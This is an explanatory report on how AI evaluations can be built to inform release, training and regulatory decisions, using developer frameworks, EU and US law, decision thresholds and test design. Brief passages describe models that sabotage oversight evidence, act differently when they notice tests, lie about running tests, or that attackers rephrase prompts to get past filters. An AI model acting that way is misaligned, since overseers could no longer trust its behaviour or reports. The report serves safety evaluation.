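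The same post contains one of the clearest decision rules a developer has published. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. The rule sets out who decides, what their options are, how long they have and what happens if the evidence remains ambiguous. An experiment that measured how often the monitor flags harmless work would help, because every false alarm that staff can't resolve in time stops a run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so the company also has to decide how widely to use it.

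On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

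The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI's accompanying guidelines want developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block a run. A model that recognises tests isn't necessarily dangerous, but it may behave well only because it has noticed the test, which would make the other evidence in the safety case much weaker. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a safety case written to them would not settle whether employees or customers should have access to the model.

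**Internal use.** A model that is never released to the public can still do damage inside the company that built it. Anthropic is concerned about systems that employees rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence people use to judge its safety. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that this kind of sabotage is unlikely. While a model's abilities are limited, the argument can rest mostly on tests showing that it couldn't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. As models become more capable, the argument will probably also need evidence about monitoring and whether the model tends to deceive people.

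Evidence on internal use may arrive after the decision to begin it. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier models. By then, the available options are to restrict the model or withdraw it. A three-week study could still inform that choice, though it would have been too slow to inform the decision to start using the model.

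**Public release.** OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. The committee therefore has to consider test results for the model's abilities and its safeguards together.

Some tests have little chance of affecting a release. OpenAI believes that monitoring after deployment may be a better way to address the risk of harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations, than evaluating the model beforehand. A researcher with a new pre-release test of manipulation would first have to persuade the company that such a test could affect its decision.

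**Release of weights.** A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it can't recall published weights or monitor how people use them. Users can train away the model's refusals, so evaluators also need to test it after a serious attempt to retrain it for harm. They should compare the results with those for models whose weights are already public, because releasing another equally capable model may add little risk.

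This kind of test also matters to companies that keep their weights private. Anthropic recommends that developers at higher capability thresholds argue that even stolen or modified weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Testing the retrained model would help a company decide how much to spend on protecting its weights.

**Level of safeguards.** Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. One evaluation can therefore affect both training and release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had designated Critical for cybersecurity.

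Whether it is worth testing the same threshold again depends on what the developer already does. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against misuse by people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Finding that a new flagship model could also help such people would not change that plan. A test of whether attackers can get past the protections might change it, as might a test at the next threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams trying to develop novel weapons. That test would measure whether the model can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. If the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would extend its protections to more kinds of use.

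Some thresholds can't be tested on a single model. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly linked to automation. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would mean making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To detect such a doubling, researchers would have to compare trends over several generations of models and work out how much of the change came from automation and how much from extra staff or computing power. A benchmark score for the latest model could contribute to that analysis but could not by itself show whether automation had doubled the speed of progress.

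### The European Union

The European Commission must decide which models face the AI Act's strictest duties. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission can therefore usually classify a model by the amount of computing used to train it, without testing it.

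Test results matter more in disputed cases. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, including benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities. In either case, an evaluator would need to show how the model compares with the most advanced ones, rather than whether it is safe.

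Once a model is in this category, its provider must evaluate it and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, turns these duties into something close to a decision rule. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk, including measurable tiers of capability, and allow a safety margin. They go ahead with development, release or use only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Each signatory chooses its own criteria and makes its own judgement, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same score.

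Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can use Article 93 to request measures that reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that fails to comply.

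An evaluation for this purpose has to withstand scrutiny by a company with a great deal to lose. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is deciding whose tests to trust. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a proposal to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

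Even a qualified outsider may not be able to prove that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for independent evaluations to serve as certification, but its testers could still check a company's claims or find specific weaknesses. A specific weakness is often easier to defend in a dispute than a general assurance, since anyone can, for example, rerun an attack to check whether it gets past a filter.

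### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the law sets no score at which a developer must stop, and no state official has to approve a release.

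A test result can still have indirect legal consequences. If a developer promises in its published framework to delay any model that crosses a certain threshold, releasing such a model could break the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The attorney general would mainly need records of what the company promised, what its tests found and what it did next, and might not need a new experiment on the model.

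This gives companies an incentive to be vague, because the state can enforce a precise published decision rule more easily than a promise of "holistic" review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under the California law and its public summary for the EU, so the document's mixture of score levels set in advance and later judgement affects the company's legal position in both places.

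New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A later agreement with the governor replaced that ban with duties modelled on California's. Under either state's law, a bad test result matters because of what the developer has promised to do about it, and does not block a release by itself.

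### RAND's advice and its ladder of tests

Evaluators who want to inform governments have to find out what a government can do. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about the work of the American think tank RAND, Wei recommends choosing capabilities that policymakers care about and can act on. His examples of existing policy tools are export controls and the Biological Weapons Convention. Evaluators can also propose a new tool. Wei accepts that choosing capabilities this way may mean testing one that isn't the most worrying in isolation.

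He advises choosing methods by balancing realism against the resources they require. RAND arranges tests on a ladder, and each step up takes more money, time and expertise.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The model picks from a list of answers |
| Open-ended questions | The model writes its own answers |
| Long-form tasks | The model works through the many steps of a complex goal, with little or no help |
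| Human uplift studies | People attempt a task with or without the model, usually in a randomised trial |

Evaluators can use quick tests to decide when to run more intensive ones. The AI Security Institute described a similar system, in which surprising results trigger the more intensive tests. Its automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with more manual work took one to two weeks, and full expert testing or uplift studies could take several weeks. A committee that meets this Friday can use only the automated tests, unless someone has already started the others or the committee is willing to postpone.

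Running more realistic tests only after an earlier test raises an alarm saves money, but it leaves the earlier test's false passes uncorrected. Suppose a multiple-choice test clears 10% of dangerous models, and an uplift study clears 5% of the dangerous models that reach it. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, the test would clear 100 and the study would clear 45 of the remaining 900, for a total of 145. Even a perfect uplift study would only reduce the total to 100. Evaluators who want fewer false passes should therefore set a low threshold for an alarm on the first test and use the more realistic tests to identify the extra false alarms.

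The AI Security Institute regards it as an open question how well the lower tiers can substitute for the higher ones. Uplift studies can help answer it. If researchers run one on several models and compare the results with scores from cheaper, lower-tier tests, they can learn which scores should cause concern and use those tests with more confidence on later models. People writing rules need this kind of general relationship, and finding it could justify an uplift study that comes too late to inform decisions about the model it tested.

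Finally, Wei recommends connecting the result to a model of the risk, a threshold and an action the policymaker could take. On its own, a score of 70% means little to an official with a minute to read the summary. He also warns against reporting only the change since the previous AI model, because a series of small increases can add up to a large one without any single report causing concern.

### Does this turn evidence into advocacy?

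Wei suggests asking whether demonstrating a capability would "activate policymaker attention and action". Evaluators who took this literally would have a reason to prefer tests likely to produce alarming results, because reassuring results seldom attract attention, even though they can be just as relevant to a decision.

Results are most likely to mislead officials when evaluators choose which ones to report after seeing them. Suppose evaluators run 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they show officials only the alarming result, the briefing could give the wrong impression even if every number in it is accurate.

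Choosing what to test because someone can act on it is much easier to defend, since that is part of making the test relevant to a decision. Some of Wei's other advice also works against exaggeration, because a threshold and an explicit model of the risk let readers see that an impressive demonstration falls short of serious danger. RAND also tests many models, so its readers rely less on a single striking case.

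Designing experiments only around powers that officials already have can still leave newer dangers untested. Biological weapons have a treaty and established agencies, so a test of whether a model helps people make them has an obvious audience. A newer danger may have neither, and if nobody tests for it, officials will have little reason to create a power to deal with it. Some of the testing budget should probably go to dangers that nobody can yet act on.

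Evaluators can keep their work honest by committing before the test to what they will recommend if the result is reassuring. For example, a team studying whether to tighten an export control could agree to advise against tightening it if the newest models help people no more than freely available models do. If the team would not be willing to publish that advice, officials should treat its alarming results as advocacy.

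## What result should change the decision?

A decision rule needs a numerical threshold, such as the score at which a committee will delay a release. The threshold depends partly on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad it would be to delay a safe one, which the committee can assess before anyone tests the model.

### How sure does the committee have to be?

Suppose a committee can release a model or delay it. Delaying a safe model causes a loss of one unit. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of *L* units, where *L* is the *loss ratio*, and the right choice causes no loss. Let *q* be the probability that the model is unsafe, given all the evidence so far.

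If the committee releases the model, its expected cost is *q* × *L*. If it delays, its expected cost is 1 − *q*, because the delay is a mistake only when the model is safe. Releasing is therefore better when *q* × *L* < 1 − *q*, which rearranges to:

*q* < 1/(1 + *L*)

With *L* = 100, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. A committee that estimates a 3% chance of danger should therefore delay, even though it thinks the model is probably safe.

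| Loss ratio (*L*) | Release only if the probability that the model is unsafe is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 30 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

When *L* is large, multiplying it by ten divides the limit by about ten. Two members who agree that a model is 98% likely to be safe can still vote differently if one thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 30 times as bad as a needless delay and the other thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad.

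*L* also depends on what the delay would achieve. If the filter that engineers are building would prevent only half of the harm, waiting for it avoids only half of the loss, so an *L* of 100 becomes 50 and the limit rises to about 2%. Adding another release option can also raise the limit. An *L* of 1,000 requires showing that a model has less than a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, which few tests could do. If releasing to a few vetted customers would cut the possible harm to a tenth, the limit for that option would be about 1%.

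The limit applies to the probability *after* the test, so the result that should change the decision also depends on what the committee believed beforehand. Suppose *L* is 100 and the committee starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe. It would delay without a test, and it should release after a pass only if safe models are at least 11 times as likely to pass as unsafe ones. For example, if 90% of safe models pass, at most about 8% of unsafe ones can pass. A committee that starts at 0.5% would release without a test. It should delay after any alarm that unsafe models set off more than twice as often as safe ones, so fairly weak evidence of danger would be enough to change its decision.

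### Who chooses the loss ratio?

Experimenters can estimate how often a model helps novices, but *L* compares harms to some people with benefits to others. No experiment can determine how many weeks of the model's useful work would make up for one death.

The acceptable risk also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $20 million in sales, and releasing an unsafe model would cost it an expected $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Counting only its own losses, the developer has an *L* of 10 and can accept a 9% chance that the model is unsafe. Now suppose an unsafe release would cost everyone, including the developer, a total of $2 billion, and the delay would also cost users $20 million in lost benefits. *L* is then $2 billion divided by $40 million, or 50, and the acceptable chance falls to about 2%. If the model has a 5% chance of being unsafe,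 the developer would release it, but a regulator counting everyone's losses would delay it.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators are more legitimate judges of acceptable risk than companies because much of the harm would fall on people outside those companies. They identify three value judgements behind any limit on acceptable risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of reducing a risk, and how to handle uncertainty, including how many false alarms to accept for each false pass.

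Regulators in other industries have seldom used systematic cost-benefit analysis to answer these questions. Most appear to have copied limits from elsewhere. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators are also especially averse to large disasters. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times less likely. A committee with the same attitude would need a larger *L* for a catastrophe than one based only on the number of victims.

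An experimenter can still make the choice easier by reporting the value of *L* at which the decision would change. If the estimated probability of danger is 3%, that value is 97/3, or about 32. The committee then only has to decide whether a bad release would be more or less than 32 times as harmful as a needless delay. Many members could judge that without agreeing on an exact figure for *L*.

### From acceptable harm to a test score

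The loss ratio determines how sure the committee has to be, but someone still has to define "unsafe" as something a test can detect. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* does this in its running example, a deployment decision where the concern is that an AI system could enable software developers without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power network.

The decision-maker cares only about the coming year and its own jurisdiction, which rules out some scenarios. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to test for attacks on them. The example then narrows the threat to insiders, meaning developers who already work for an infrastructure operator.

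The next step is to find a *critical capability*, one that would make a real difference to what such a person could do. In the example, this is the ability to spread from one computer to others inside the operator's network. General programming doesn't qualify because these people can already program, and researching the target from outside doesn't qualify because they work there.

| Step | In the running example |
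|---|---|
| Acceptable harm | Not specified |
| Threat scenario | An employee without security expertise attacks the operator from inside |
| Critical capability | Spreading through the internal network |
| Capability threshold | The system's code spreads and causes damage in 10% of attempts, despite the security products the operator has to use |
| Test score | For instance, the share of attempts that succeed on a replica of the network |

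The threshold refers to security products because code that ordinary defences would stop is unlikely to do much damage. But the example's 10% figure is a working assumption and is not based on an estimate of harm.

To justify the 10% threshold, the decision-maker would have to start from the top of the table. Suppose officials accept at most a 1% chance per year that the system leads to a serious attack. They expect one employee a year to attempt an attack with its help, and believe that backups and manual controls would prevent serious damage in nine out of ten cases where the code works. If the code works in 10% of attempts, the annual risk is 1 × 10% × 10%, or 1%, so the threshold is right. It would have to be 2.5% if they expected four attempts a year, and could be 40% if they expected one every four years.

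These invented figures show which assumptions matter most. The experiment measures only how often the code works. Police and intelligence agencies would have to estimate how many people would try, and the operator's engineers know more about the backups. The number of attempts per person also matters, since an employee who could try ten times unnoticed, with a 10% chance each time, would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

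*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* sets three requirements for a capability threshold:

- It must be reasonably convenient to measure.
- It must correspond strongly to the threat, with a reason to think that a model at that level makes the harm more likely.
- It must be easy to resolve, so that experts looking at the results would agree on whether the model has crossed it.

The 10% threshold does well on measurement and agreement if the evaluators name the security products and run enough attempts to distinguish 10% from nearby rates. How well it corresponds to the threat depends on assumptions like those above. A threshold such as "meaningful help to an attacker" is obviously about the threat, but experts could look at the same transcripts and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

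Evaluators can also set a threshold relative to what attackers can already do, without estimating harm. This is easier, but it assumes that the present level of danger is acceptable and that any noticeable increase is not.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The officials in the example could write their rule directly in terms of harm and refuse any system that adds more than a 1% annual chance of a serious attack. Other industries often use risk thresholds like this. American aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours.

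The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit what people care about, whereas a capability threshold can restrict a harmless ability or allow a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also let a committee compare dangers in the same units. If separate teams set the capability thresholds for biology and hacking, the company could tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other without anyone having chosen to.

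The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rely heavily on models and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model could exploit this uncertainty to produce a low estimate. It would have more trouble disputing a test result, such as whether a model's code worked in 10% of attempts.

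Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A company or regulator would define the acceptable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This seems right, since risk is the hardest thing to estimate, and people have the strongest reasons to distort the estimate when they are making the final decision. But the risk estimate still affects the decision through the capability threshold. If officials are wrong by a factor of ten about how many people would attempt an attack, their capability threshold will be wrong by about the same factor.

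Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues also advise against basing a decision on a risk threshold alone. Crossing the threshold could instead require the company to notify its board or run deeper tests, and a decision rule can specify that response in advance. Many industries use two limits. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI committee could similarly delay a release above one limit, approve it below a lower one, and restrict access in between.

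Whoever sets a risk threshold also has to specify which harms count towards it and over what period. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. A company that applied its whole limit separately to biology, hacking and loss of control could accept three times the risk it intended. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit the insider attack, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

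### Safety margins

A model can become more dangerous between tests as engineers train it further or give it better tools. If a committee acts only when a test shows that the model has reached the dangerous level, the model may have passed that level weeks earlier. A *safety margin* is the gap between the level at which the committee acts and the level it considers dangerous.

The margin should depend on how fast the capability grows and how long the committee needs to respond. Take the threshold of 10% of attempts, and suppose the success rate doubles every four months. The developer tests every six months and needs another two months to install a safeguard, so up to eight months could pass between a reassuring test and a working safeguard. The rate could double twice in that time, so the committee should act at 2.5%. If the developer tested every two months, the gap would be only four months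 and the committee could wait until 5%. More frequent tests cost more, but they allow a smaller margin and so cause fewer false alarms.

The calculation requires the developer to commit to a testing schedule, and many have not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on how often they promised to test. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. If dangerous abilities grow in step with the performance Naver measures, they could also increase almost sixfold between tests, so the company would need to act at about one-sixth of the dangerous level.

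Some developers plan to apply safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) described doing this for its "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added a set of "tracked" levels in some domains. Early safeguards help only if someone can tell that a model is getting close to the threshold. A test that models pass only once they are dangerous gives no warning, so evaluators also need some easier tasks.

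A margin can also make a rule stricter than anyone intended. A committee that chooses an *L* of 100 has already accounted for a false pass being worse than a false alarm. If the evaluators and then their manager each lower the threshold for that same reason, they have effectively chosen a much larger *L* without discussing it. Each margin should have its own written reason, such as growth between tests or possible measurement error.

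### xAI's two limits

xAI, which develops the Grok models, published two unusually clear thresholds in August 2025. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a model was acceptable for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. MASK compares what a model says when someone asks it a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie.

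Both limits are easy to measure, and experts could easily agree on whether a model had met them, but their connection to harm is much less clear. xAI wrote that it was particularly concerned with events causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but did not explain how either limit followed from that. That December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adopted the definition in California's law, which changed the number that counted as catastrophic to 50 deaths or serious injuries, but kept both limits the same. Limits calculated from expected harm would normally need recalculating when the definition of harm changes, though leaving them unchanged does not prove they were arbitrary.

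xAI tries to block several critical steps towards a weapon, so one possible harm model for the 1 in 20 limit is that someone who needs help with all of them might give up after repeated refusals. This works only if the 5% of questions that the model answers exclude the most important ones. An average can't show this, because a model could refuse 19 minor questions and answer the one that an attacker is stuck on. An attacker could also rephrase a refused question. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 wordings would give the attacker better than even odds. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but the limit would need some assumption about how persistently attackers rephrase.

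The acceptable answer rate should also depend on how much the model knows. A weak model's answers may be useless, while a few from a strong model could cause serious damage. xAI applied the same 1 in 20 limit to both. The limit may also have been too easy to meet. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even when testers tried to get past its safeguards. If models do as well on the restricted questions, the limit would rarely delay a release.

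The dishonesty limit is harder to defend. xAI included it because deception could make people more likely to lose control of an AI system. But if safety depended on a model's honesty, a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would be far too unreliable. Otherwise, there would be no obvious reason to block one that lied 51% of the time. The limit could still catch an extreme failure, such as a training error that made a model lie constantly, but that is a modest purpose for the only numerical limit on loss of control.

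The AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. It also says xAI wrote that the MASK results for its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, did not raise serious concerns because people were unlikely to use the model as a general assistant. The published limit contained no exception for coding models. An exception might have been reasonable if xAI had written it beforehand, though a coding assistant that lies about whether it ran its tests can cause trouble too.

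By the summer of 2026, xAI had dropped both numbers. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, refers to acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and a final decision based on "an overall judgment", but doesn't say how large the margin is. This allows xAI to consider better evidence than two benchmark scores, but outsiders can no longer check whether a model met the company's limits. xAI could have preserved that check, with little downside, by keeping the old numbers as minimum requirements alongside the broader judgement.

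### What other companies have published

Most companies had published even less that could be checked. Stelling and colleagues, whose assessment first appeared in December 2025, scored each policy against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best feature of every company's policy would have scored 54%.

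Companies did especially badly on the steps that connect harm to a threshold. None defined its acceptable level of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had chosen an acceptable level. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds. No company scored more than 50% on showing that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

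The assessment includes examples of policies that complete some of the steps and leave out others.

| Company | What it published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The probability of such harm it would accept |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research "from historical rates" | The size of the increase, for which an earlier version gave doubling as an example |
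| Meta | A threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | A fixed level of danger, since the threshold depends on what other models can do |

OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is closer to complete. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. The threshold is specific enough to determine whether a model has crossed it, although the choice of one-fifth still needs a reason.

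The scores are based on published documents, so a company could have careful calculations that it keeps private, or fail to follow the ones it publishes. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a policy contained a threshold, not whether the threshold was sensible, and they applied standards that older industries took decades to develop. Their finding that no company had set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of 1 in 20. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their policies, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, still found that the updated policies of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

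Some of these gaps exist because risk is hard to estimate, but a developer can still publish its assumptions. It could state that it chose a 10% threshold because it expects about one serious attempt a year and believes other defences would stop nine in ten. Outside experts could then challenge either figure, and the developer would know which threshold to change if they were right.

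## How is the experiment designed to give a verdict?

A committee that has a threshold still needs an experiment that can show whether a model is above or below it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a method for planning similar decisions, called the *Data Quality Objectives process*, because its staff and the companies it regulates often have to judge from a few samples whether a site or a load of waste is clean enough. Planners complete the method's seven steps before anyone collects the data. They can return to an earlier step if a later one shows that the plan costs too much or can't answer the question.

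### The seven steps

EPA's *Guidance for the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2000) includes the example of a waste incinerator in the Midwest. The plant had been sending its ash to an ordinary municipal landfill, but it had begun to burn a new kind of waste that might contain cadmium, a toxic metal. The company decided to test each container of ash before it left the site and wanted the results within a week. The revised edition, *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006), gives the error limits and the sampling design.

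1. *State the problem.* The plant manager has to decide where to send each container, with advice from an engineer, a chemist and a quality assurance specialist.
2. *Identify the goal of the study.* Hazardous ash must go to a specially approved landfill, which costs more. Other ash can go to the ordinary one.
3. *Identify the information needed.* The planners need to know how much cadmium leaches out of the ash in a standard laboratory test.
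4. *Define the boundaries.* They will judge one container at a time, because a pilot study found that the ash varied little within a container but considerably between containers.
5. *Develop the analytic approach.* They will compare the container's average with the limit of 1.0 milligrams per litre.
6. *Specify the acceptable errors.* A container exactly at the limit may have at most a 5% chance of passing. One at 0.75 may have at most a 20% chance of causing a false alarm.
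7. *Develop the plan for collecting data.* Workers take 64 scoops of ash, mix them into eight samples, and send two portions of each sample to a laboratory.

The 2000 edition called the last step "Optimize the Design", which describes it better, since the aim is to find the cheapest plan that stays within the error limits. A scoop costs $10 to collect and an analysis costs $150. Analysing all 64 scoops separately would cost $10,240. Mixing them reduces the number of analyses to 16 and the total cost to $3,040. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, because the planners expected most of the variation to come from the ash and very little from the laboratory.

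They also chose to assume that the ash was hazardous until the samples showed otherwise, because putting toxic waste in an ordinary landfill would be worse than paying too much to dispose of harmless ash.

### The gray region

No affordable test can reliably distinguish a container at 0.99 from one at 1.01. The planners therefore accepted that they would often misjudge containers between 0.75 and 1.0, where a false alarm would have only minor consequences. EPA calls this range the *gray region*.

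In the pilot study, individual scoops had a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average of 64 scoops has a random error of about 0.6/√64, or 0.075. To give a container at the limit only a 5% chance of passing, the manager has to set the pass mark for the measured average at about 0.88 (1.0 − 1.645 × 0.075). A container whose true average is 0.75 would then pass about 95% of the time. One at 0.95 would pass only 16% of the time, so the company would usually pay for the expensive landfill even though the container is within the limit.

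Planners can narrow the gray region by taking more samples, but halving its width takes about four times as many. The agency advises them to start with a 1% limit on each type of error, estimate what that would cost, and record their reasons if they relax it. It warns against adopting figures such as 5% and 20% out of habit.

### Applying the steps to a release test

Suppose a company wants to release a chat model with a filter that should stop it from helping people with a dangerous biological procedure.

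| Step | Release test |
|---|---|
| State the problem | The release committee has six weeks to decide whether the filter is good enough |
| Identify the goal | Release the model, or delay it for a month to strengthen the filter |
| Identify the information needed | How often skilled testers get usable help, as judged by biologists |
| Define the boundaries | This version of the model and filter, in text conversations of up to an hour |
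| Develop the analytic approach | Compare the share of successful attempts with a limit of 1% |
| Specify the acceptable errors | At most a 5% chance of passing a model at 1%, and at most a 20% chance of delaying one at 0.2% |
| Develop the plan | Find the smallest number of attempts that meets both error limits |

The gray region here runs from 0.2% to 1%. The committee would like to release a model at 0.7%, but has decided not to pay for a test that could reliably distinguish that model from one at 1%. The test also couldn't inform a later decision about whether to publish the model's weights, because anyone with the weights can remove the filter.

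### Writing the safety case first

The release probably depends on more than the filter. The developer can find out what else it needs to test by drafting the safety case before running any experiments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and then published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A developer can fill in the claims first and see which have no evidence.

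For the chat model, the draft might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence so far | How to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of skilled attempts get past the filter | None | Run the release test |
| The testers are as skilled as the likely misusers | Their qualifications | See whether they can beat a filter with a known weakness |
| Staff would block someone who kept trying | A monitoring system that nobody has tested | Have testers make repeated attempts without warning the staff |
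| Nobody can obtain the model without the filter | Last year's security audit | Commission a new audit |

The draft shows why the claim about monitoring is important. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that cut the rate to 0.5% would still leave a 39% chance. If staff blocked the person after ten attempts, the chance would be under 10% with the present filter. The developer might therefore learn more from an inexpensive test of the monitoring than from a more precise test of the filter.

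*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions that are easy to leave out of such a case: that evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to stop development if the justification is inadequate. They also think nobody can currently justify the third assumption when the danger is a model acting on its own, so for that kind of risk their rule would amount to a ban for now. Developers who think the danger is remote will reject the rule, but the list is useful for planning whether or not one accepts it.

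A developer who writes the safety case first may look only for evidence that supports it, so the draft should state which result would defeat each claim. The methods are also new, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds that safety cases about alignment differ significantly from established practice in other industries.

### Why "is there an effect?" is often the wrong question

Researchers usually analyse a trial by testing whether the effect differs from zero. IDinsight's working paper *Informing specific decisions with data and evidence* argues that this suits academic readers, who are sceptical of any new finding. A decision-maker may instead need to know whether the effect exceeds a certain size, which of two options is better, or whether a new option is no worse than the current one (a *noninferiority* test).

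Suppose a committee will release a model only if it raises the share of novices who complete a dangerous plan by less than 10 percentage points. The usual test can mislead the committee, as two hypothetical uplift studies show.

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 60 | 5,000 |
| Success with the model | 40% | 23% |
| Success without it | 25% | 20% |
| Difference (95% interval) | 15 points (−1.5 to 31.5) | 3 points (1.4 to 4.6) |
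| Does it differ from zero? | Not established | Yes |
| Is it below 10 points? | Not established | Yes |

If the committee asked only whether the effect differed from zero, it might release the model in the small study, even though that model could be raising success by 30 points. It might also delay the model in the large study, even though that model's effect, while real, is well within the limit. Asking whether the effect is below 10 points avoids both mistakes.

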